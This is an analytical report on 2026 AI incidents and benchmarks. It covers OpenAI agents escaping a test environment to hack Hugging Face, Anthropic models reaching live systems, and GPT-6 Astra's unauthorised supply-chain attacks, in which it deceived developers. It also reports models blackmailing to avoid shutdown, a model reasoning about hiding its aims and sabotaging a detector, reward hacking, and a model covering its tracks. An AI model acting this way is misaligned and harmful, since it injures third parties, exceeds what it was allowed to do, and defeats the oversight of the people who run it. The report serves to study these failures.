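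Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work therefore supports much of OpenAI's account of July but does not independently check the company's claim that cheating rose during training.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises three cases, which the company had disclosed on 30 July, and traces them to a misconfigured third-party environment that left the models with internet access. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 was intentionally given access to the live internet and took unauthorised actions there. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

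Anthropic at first described the three July cases as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Fortune (2026). An aligned model behaves as its developers and users want. The company also pointed out that, of the three models involved, only the newest had stopped when it concluded that the system it had breached was not part of the exercise.

By 31 August, Anthropic was giving alignment more weight in its explanation of the incidents. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it blamed lapses in operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to achieve a narrow goal. A model using motivated reasoning might, for example, explain away signs that its target is real.

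Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). The company said the pauses in some training environments gave it time to add real-time monitoring and make its isolated test systems more secure (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

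In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors". In effect, Anthropic admitted that some of its environments rewarded misconduct. This is weaker evidence about cause than OpenAI's examples because it does not link a particular reward to a particular incident.

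### An experiment on how cheating spreads

Anthropic had earlier tested whether a model that learns to cheat in RL also learns other misconduct, and described the experiment in the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers told a model about several ways to fool coding tests, by adding documents about them to its training text or describing them in its instructions. One trick was to make the test program stop early and report success. They then trained the model with RL on real Anthropic coding environments where such tricks would work.

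The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests for other misconduct, which the RL had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its replies. When it worked as a coding agent on the project's own software, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

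Ordinary chat-style safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. A third remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think a model links cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthens all of it, and that permitting cheating in the instructions weakens the link.

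This is better evidence of cause than OpenAI's because the researchers controlled the training and could change one part of it at a time. But they also taught the model the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked. The experiment shows that learned cheating can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

It may also be a poor match for the July break-in. The agents looked up answers, probed systems and left notes, all of which they had done in training, so they had to generalise little beyond applying this behaviour to a new and more valuable target. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about deceiving people, whereas Anthropic's experimental model reasoned about malicious goals. Inoculation prompting would probably have done little for Hugging Face, since it limits what cheating leads to but still allows the cheating, which caused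 the damage in July.

### The missing comparison

OpenAI's reports show that some cheating earned rewards, that cheating became more common, and that the finished model cheated. They do not include the experiment needed to show that rewards for cheating caused the break-in. For that, OpenAI would need to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on the original environments and the other on the same set with the exploitable environments repaired or removed, and then have both attempt ExploitGym under identical conditions.

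Growing skill could explain part of that sequence, because a model that gets better at finding weaknesses will find more of them even if it is no more inclined to use them. OpenAI also improved its monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour it had just seen. The improved monitors are more likely to find such behaviour in old records, but that alone does not explain why the rate rose within a single run.

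Comparing the two models in the incident does not show whether rewards for cheating contributed either. Nearly all the agents that took part ran on the research model, but outsiders cannot tell which model was more prone to misconduct without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each. Any difference in rates might also come from the models' skill or budgets rather than from the rewards in their training.

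The evidence for the other causes is stronger because OpenAI compared behaviour with and without the production harness, across different budgets, and between solved and unsolved tasks. The harness result in particular comes from changing the setup and measuring the effect, though only in preliminary experiments. These comparisons did not test whether the cyber race with Anthropic shaped OpenAI's training methods, as the Financial Times' sources claimed.

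A controlled comparison doesn't require the largest models. In August, while its biggest planned RL run was on hold, OpenAI was already doing smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved. A second run with repaired environments would show how much of the cheating comes from the rewards, at least for a smaller model.

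## Intelligence, training or carelessness as the explanation of dangerous behaviour

Until someone runs that experiment, people can attribute the Hugging Face break-in to the models' intelligence, their training or OpenAI's carelessness. The choice affects how outsiders read benchmark results, because a lab that presents misconduct as a by-product of intelligence is also advertising its model's capabilities.

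### How the labs word it

OpenAI's first statement stressed its models' skill. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes the company calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The same week, according to Forlini, Greg Brockman told journalists that the attack highlighted how good OpenAI's models were at cyber security, and that defenders should have the same abilities. OpenAI's post about the incident ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to the models.

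OpenAI's August technical report contains two explanations, in separate chapters. The chapter on security lessons starts from rising capabilities. In it, OpenAI describes agents that found unknown flaws, built attacks on them and got into "hardened production environments", and urges other organisations to update their defences. In the chapter on alignment lessons, OpenAI calls the same events an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents, in addition to the rewarded cheating. Both chapters can be accurate, since the first covers what the agents managed to do and the second covers why they tried. But someone who read only the first would be more impressed by the models than someone who read only the second.

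Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also used both kinds of explanation. *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and that this general progress, more than any single incident, called for caution. In a later interview with Fortune, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he put more weight on training. He said that no lab had solved alignment, and that he got nervous when he heard that people felt safe continuing to train because their model was "a nice guy".

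Anthropic has attributed its models' hacking skill to general improvements and their blackmail in tests to stories on the internet. Any company would like to take credit for its product's abilities and blame outsiders for its faults, which is a reason to check both claims, though skill and misconduct may well have different origins.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations and published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), which describes the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained these abilities, and *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes its description of them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises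 Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

Training a model to repair code could plausibly also make it better at attacking code, because both require working out which inputs make the software misbehave and why. In Surge AI's experiment, practice on office tasks improved a model's software engineering, so a spill-over from repair to attack would not be surprising.

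However, "not explicitly trained" describes Anthropic's intentions, and training can teach things that nobody intended. The Substack writer uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, conjectures that Mythos learned some of its hacking skill from flawed coding environments. On this account, whenever the model exploited a gap in a grader, RL rewarded it for spotting and breaking a system's assumptions, which is also what a hacker does. Such rewards do occur, since OpenAI described an agent that earned a high reward by breaking into a hidden software library, but that was at a different lab. Uberdavid doesn't measure how much these rewards added to Mythos's skill, and nobody outside Anthropic can say. Anthropic could find out by comparing models trained on faulty environments with models trained on repaired ones, a comparison that OpenAI's reports lack.

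Evidence of the model's skill also comes from outside Anthropic. AISI found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access, though the main test network was small and weakly defended. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn separate flaws into usable components and combine them into a complete attack. They describe this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

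### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced invented dilemmas. In the best-known test, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of attempts.

In May 2026, Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail threats to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the researchers mentioned science fiction in particular. According to The Next Web (2026), the test resembled the premise of those stories, and Claude did what AI systems do in them.

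Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two hypotheses the company considered about the cause of dangerous behaviour. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded it, or it came from pre-training and post-training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. To investigate, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on the alignment data, on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off.

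This is good evidence that the alignment training of the time was too weak for agents. It is weaker evidence about the first hypothesis, because a run focused on alignment data can't show how rewards in coding or other agentic environments affected the behaviour. Anthropic describes further experiments on the origin of the behaviour in a longer post.

The remedies provide more direct evidence about the story explanation. Training on examples in which Claude resisted temptations much like those in the test cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the same examples so that Claude also reasoned about its values cut it to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a different set of examples, 28 times smaller, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. In another experiment, it trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories in which an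 AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although this material was unrelated to the test scenario.

So text about AI can change how a model behaves. But these stories might have helped even if stories about evil AI didn't cause the blackmail. A direct test would be to pre-train two small models, one with stories about evil AI and one without, and compare their behaviour as agents.

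Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a good score on a safety test, like one on a capability test, may reflect training on similar material rather than general improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate close to zero after training on imitations of the scenario, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Researchers later reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

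### The case for carelessness

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, does not see the Hugging Face break-in as the work of a rogue intelligence. He argues that it was unsurprising, because OpenAI had connected a model without its usual guardrails to a harness good at hacking and asked it to hack. The model's choice of its own route was not odd either, because ExploitGym's creators had reported that agents often got in through a different flaw from the one they were given.

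Newport therefore calls the real issue "sloppiness". AI companies know that models produce strange plans, so they have to restrict what a harness can carry out. He takes the motive from the Financial Times report and also cites its claim that OpenAI staff were "unsurprised". He writes that malicious intent makes no sense for a model with a static architecture.

He wrote this in late July, and OpenAI's chronology from August supports his point about carelessness. On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent that was scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents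 had a new message board running the next day. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the first message board.

The trouble had started earlier, in a training run on 8 May, when an agent that couldn't open some linked files tried to break out through the same server. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI was unaware of the problem for most of the next two months. It detected the July attack on the 19th, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard was struck that OpenAI had only now added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thinks should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cyber security at Meta, said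 OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely.

But carelessness caused by competition can't be the whole explanation. Meta and Anthropic have disclosed attacks by their own models, and competition may have made both of them and OpenAI careless. AISI, however, has no model to sell, and it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model still submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project, whose owner noticed and rejected it. Weak containment explains how agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, but not why so many of them tried. Many people who worry about such attempts do not think the models are malicious, so Newport's remark about intent doesn't rebut their argument.

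### The case that a capable system with a goal is the danger

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts many of the same facts. He acknowledges that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails and might have botched the test environment, and that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to do. But he replies that misalignment was always going to work this way.

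He illustrates this with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI converts the world into paperclips and kills everyone while still following its instructions. Critics used to object that language models have no such goals because they only predict text. Alexander answers that labs now also train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, which gives them a drive to succeed. In a harmless example, GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5 per cent of unrelated requests, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator.

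Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes a similar case against Oli Buckley, a cyber security professor who told Live Science that the models had not developed "their own agenda". In *Going rogue*, Häggström mostly accepts Buckley's facts but objects to people taking comfort from them. The phrase "didn't go rogue" is no reason to stop worrying if it also describes a machine that destroys the world while following orders.

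Much of this dispute is about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cyber security professor, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" because it did what it was asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that it had, because its behaviour went so far beyond what OpenAI intended. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge makes a more useful distinction. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that the models pursued the assigned goal in an unexpected way, and that the greater worry is a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another.

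Alexander also gives evidence that a model can recognise misconduct and continue. On a misconfigured machine, a Claude Mythos model came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and according to Alexander the output showed the model thinking about how to cover its tracks. Such translations can be wrong, and this is a single case, but the episode would be hard to explain as merely an accident of how the instructions were worded.

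Alexander's account explains how the problem can arise better than it predicts how often it will. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Nolan that recent frontier models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models". Results since then are more mixed. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models tested on CheatBench, had by far the lowest cheating score. Anthropic's work on blackmail also shows that training can reduce a dangerous tendency, at least on the tests that reveal it.

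### Ability, tendency and opportunity

These readings conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different questions. Alexander and Häggström ask why the agents tended to attack, Newport asks what OpenAI's setup allowed, and Brockman was talking about what the agents could do. Researchers call the ability to do something capability, and call the tendency to do it when given the chance propensity. The table separates capability, propensity and opportunity for the three cases.

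| Case | Ability it required | Why the model tended to do it | What the setup allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Finding unknown flaws and combining them | Rewarded cheating and impossible tasks, on OpenAI's account | No cyber filters, and a package server with a route to the internet |
| Mythos escaping a test environment | Breaking out of an isolated system | Testers told it to try | A test of whether it could escape |
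| Blackmail | Writing a threatening message | Text from pre-training, on Anthropic's account | An invented scenario in which a threat could prevent a shutdown |

The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have happened without the combination of the model's intelligence, its training and carelessness in running the test. A much weaker model could not have found the flaw in the package server, and a model with no habit of cheating would have had little reason to look for it. A properly isolated test would have kept even a reckless agent away from Hugging Face. Asking how hard each factor would have been to change is more useful than asking which one was the cause. OpenAI wanted the model to have the ability, since ExploitGym exists to measure it. The rewards are difficult to repair across millions of attempts, but stopping the run on 27 June would have been easy.

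The three explanations are not fully independent, because the setup can also change how a model tends to behave, as OpenAI's production harness did in the company's later experiments. OpenAI also tried its review model on some records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

An early version of Mythos escaped its isolated environment because Anthropic had told it to try. Its success is therefore evidence of ability, and only what it did beyond the instruction is evidence of a tendency. According to Alexander, a Mythos model that had reached the open internet posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked, and he could not explain why. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents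 involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved" but said that reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to be completely absent.

The blackmail case is the opposite. Intelligence explains little, because almost any modern language model can write a threatening message, and the testers had arranged the opportunity. The case is interesting almost entirely because of the model's tendency to blackmail.

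Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one that posed its greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because a model's ability is separate from its tendency to misbehave. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists the reasons: a more capable model does more harm when it misbehaves, uses methods that people find harder to follow, and gives its users an incentive to supervise it less. Hypothetically, if a new model misbehaved half as often but did ten times the damage each time, the expected damage would be five times as high.

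Whether Anthropic really reduced the tendency is disputed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, argued that the company only "superficially" trained away visible signs of strategic thinking about unwanted actions, and that those signs had been a useful warning. Behavioural tests alone can't settle this, because a model that has lost the tendency gets the same score as one that still has it but no longer shows it.

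### Two AISI tests of Astra and Sol

Models of similar ability can misbehave at different rates, which suggests that intelligence itself does not produce misconduct. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 finished within two tasks of each other on DeepSWE, but their overall CheatBench scores were 75 and 39.

An AISI test seems to point the other way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which models could attack software outside the scope of their task. In a supply chain attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security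 reviews. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first submitted harmless contributions to win a reviewer's approval.

Each of these rates combines a tendency with an ability:

$$P(\text{completes attack}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds if it tries})$$

Astra's completion rate is about 4.6 times Sol's. Astra could have tried 4.6 times as often with the same chance of success, tried equally often with 4.6 times the chance of success, or differed from Sol in both ways. The completion rates alone are not enough to tell which.

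A second AISI test shows that the models do differ greatly in ability. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models were told to take control of the research systems, so the test measured skill at an assigned attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, whereas Sol failed every time. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Those flaws limit what the result implies about real companies, but they hardly explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

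Some of Astra's higher rate of out-of-scope attacks therefore probably came from skill, so it doesn't show that Astra was 4.6 times as willing to break the rules. AISI could separate skill from willingness by counting attempts as well as completed attacks, or by instructing every model to carry out the same supply chain attack and comparing how often each succeeded.

Astra's conduct before the attacks is more informative about its tendency, and it is mixed. It often asked for permission, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. According to Punto Informatico, it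 justified some actions by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

AISI's main reservation is that models may notice they are in a simulation, which could distort the result in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or attack freely because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt. The cyber filters were also off, as in July, so the rates were not measured on the product most customers use.

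### Is the danger a sales pitch?

In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its Claude Mythos model. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called it "clearly incredible marketing" to warn about the model while restricting it to a select few. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million.

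This argument has some merit. Danger is a selling point for a hacking tool, and a restricted release makes access a privilege. Axios wrote in *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) that Anthropic's safety evaluation "reads like a thriller". Such coverage reaches people who would never look at a benchmark table.

The bomb shelter comparison is less fair about the terms Anthropic offered. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Anthropic was funding $100 million of usage credits for the chosen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before such models became widely available. Anthropic was not charging them $100 million for protection, though free credits can also win customers. In June it released a model of the same class to the public. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune that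 the company had become more confident in its guardrails (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). The guardrails passed most requests in high-risk areas to a weaker model, which makes the product worse for customers doing legitimate security work.

OpenAI could be accused of the same thing. In the month of Altman's remark, Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is having a really weird week* (2026) cited a report that OpenAI would give its next model only to selected companies, and called OpenAI's new policy proposals a likely "desperate PR move". In August, Altman still rejected the idea of keeping powerful models to "a chosen few", according to SmarterX.

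After the Hugging Face break-in, some people suspected that OpenAI had staged it. Häggström criticised Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor, for suggesting to a Swedish newspaper that it might have been a publicity stunt. Forlini found no evidence of staging and noted reports that OpenAI's own safety teams were alarmed. Staging is also unlikely because Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and a company planning a publicity stunt would be unlikely to let its victim announce it first. Alexander raises a more realistic suspicion, that OpenAI confessed because law enforcement was already investigating.

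A lab could easily issue warnings it did not believe, but it has more to lose by delaying its work. In August OpenAI paused internal work that lacked its new safeguards, and its largest planned RL run was on hold. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI then suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour like that in AISI's simulations. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a lab that waits several weeks can lose first place and the sales that go with it. It is hard to see why a lab would risk that for a danger it had made up.

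The delays had limits. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reported on 2 December that OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release two weeks earlier. OpenAI said it had added stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. So it had given up one version but kept competing. Lawsuits and regulators also give a company reasons to pause after a public incident, even if its managers are not especially worried. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the labs "lousy messengers" on AI safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them, which seems about right. They can believe in a danger and still describe it in a way that flatters their products.

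The pauses are weaker evidence for intelligence as the explanation, because the labs used them to change things other than the models' intelligence. Anthropic worked on its monitoring, test systems and training environments. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the risks are under control, before any large RL run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman accepted that such measures slow development and said that competition should never justify recklessness. Both companies still intended to build more capable models, and they set out to fix the training and containment.

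## Whether the gains hold outside the benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI planned more capable models, expecting the recent gains in ability to continue. Controlled experiments suggest that models that practice on coding tasks also improve on unfamiliar ones, but nearly all of those tests paired a written specification with an automatic grader. Labs have less chance to prepare their models for paid work, unsolved problems and software that people choose to download.

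### Freelance jobs judged by people

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects span 23 fields and took more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, redesigned with a differently shaped stone. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

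When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8 per cent (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. By October the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about a fifth, according to IT Brew. The rise from 6 projects to 38 is far too large to be due to chance.

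Some of the gain may come from the setup, though. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, with desktop software and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2 per cent in a different harness. Rerunning it in the new setup would show how much the setup added. At $50 per project, that would cost at most $12,000 in model use, plus the evaluators' time.

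The Center also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25 per cent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, against 8.3. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. Only a judge that opened the 3D file would notice. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress. But its pass rates were accurate only for models like those it was tuned on, and a lab that used such a judge as an RL grader would probably train its models to fake more pictures.

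A lab could try to raise its human-judged score by training on freelance jobs in the same fields, but its AI would have to get good at those jobs to satisfy the evaluators. The greater risk is assuming that the result covers more kinds of work than it does. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center, found that the early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could do a whole profession's work. The index does not test, for example, whether AI can adapt when a client changes the requirements partway through a project.

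The projects also show why coding results are a poor guide to other work. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks are harder for a model if they take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. A model with a horizon of many hours on software tasks may still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

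### Mathematics with and without a known answer

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains original problems that mathematicians wrote for the test. The top problems can take a specialist several days. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 43 problems. The model submits a short program that returns the answer. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 in early 2026. Fable 5 reached 88 per cent that June, and in September OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

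OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, so it may have had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a check on an earlier version of the test, in which OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If access had helped, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The groups are small, though, and Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. OpenAI's access was exclusive, so it can't explain Anthropic's rise to 88 per cent.

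Training on similar problems could still have raised these scores. Because a program can check the answers, labs can easily turn such problems into RL tasks. A model can also reach a correct answer without a proof. Comparisons over time also need care, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that an update in June addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

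*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on problems that have no known answers. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

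Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, in which Astra solved three more. Each of these three solutions cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so the budget had limited the score. But Astra solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts, and the extra attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000.

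The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore produce the right idea but run out of money while formalising it.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of them to OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. A score of 3 per cent in September was therefore a poor guide to what labs could do with their own methods and budgets. Outsiders can't judge how much of this progress came from better models, because labs have disclosed little about their spending or how many attempts failed.

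A correct proof of an open problem is a real result even if the model was trained narrowly, but the result can look more general than it is, since a lab can direct its training and computing power at Lean and at Erdős's favourite fields. Lean removes the need to trust the model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on ten earlier proofs by Astra. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters.

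### A security test made from new flaws

OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws dated June to August 2026. The Italian site Noze, summarising the tables in OpenAI's announcement, reports that Astra scored 39 per cent on a version without historical flaws.

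Some or all of that 61-point fall may come from the newer flaws being harder to exploit, rather than from memorisation. Testing a model trained before either set of flaws became public would help to separate the two explanations. That model could not have memorised the answers to either set, so the gap between its two scores would show roughly how much harder the newer set is. Any drop for Astra beyond that gap would point to memorisation.

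### A steady rise across many tests

Epoch AI's combined index rises more smoothly than any single test. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June 2026. Their 90 per cent intervals, about 133 to 138 and 159 to 166, are far apart.

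Training for one test would barely move the index, but a lab could prepare for many of them, since the index draws on published tests and most have answers that a program can check. RL on checkable tasks is also central to how labs make reasoning models. We would therefore expect the faster rise if RL improved reasoning in general, but also if it mostly improved performance on benchmark-style questions. A second index made only from tests released after each model's training ended would help distinguish these explanations, although the models could still be familiar with the formats.

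### More code and slightly more software

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench measure whether a patch passes its tests, but customers benefit only if the software ships and they use it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) summarises research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

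At the top of that range, developers would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, which is less than half as many releases per unit of activity as before. This doesn't show that the models write bad code, because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test them, and faster coding may only lengthen the queue for those steps. Downloads also depend on whether anyone needs the product. Of the three measures, coding activity is the easiest for a model trained on coding tasks to raise, because the model produces it directly.

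### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose using long, messy tasks, which they call "open-world evaluations", alongside benchmarks. They define these evaluations by five features: the setting is live, each task would take a person days or weeks, there are very few tasks, evaluators may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test, and they judge the agent mainly by reading the record of what it did. They treat these features as a matter of degree, so a long task in an isolated environment can still qualify.

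In an App Store test, researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple breathing-exercise app. They gave it a computer, an email account and an Apple developer account, and told it that this was an evaluation. In about 45 minutes it wrote the app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

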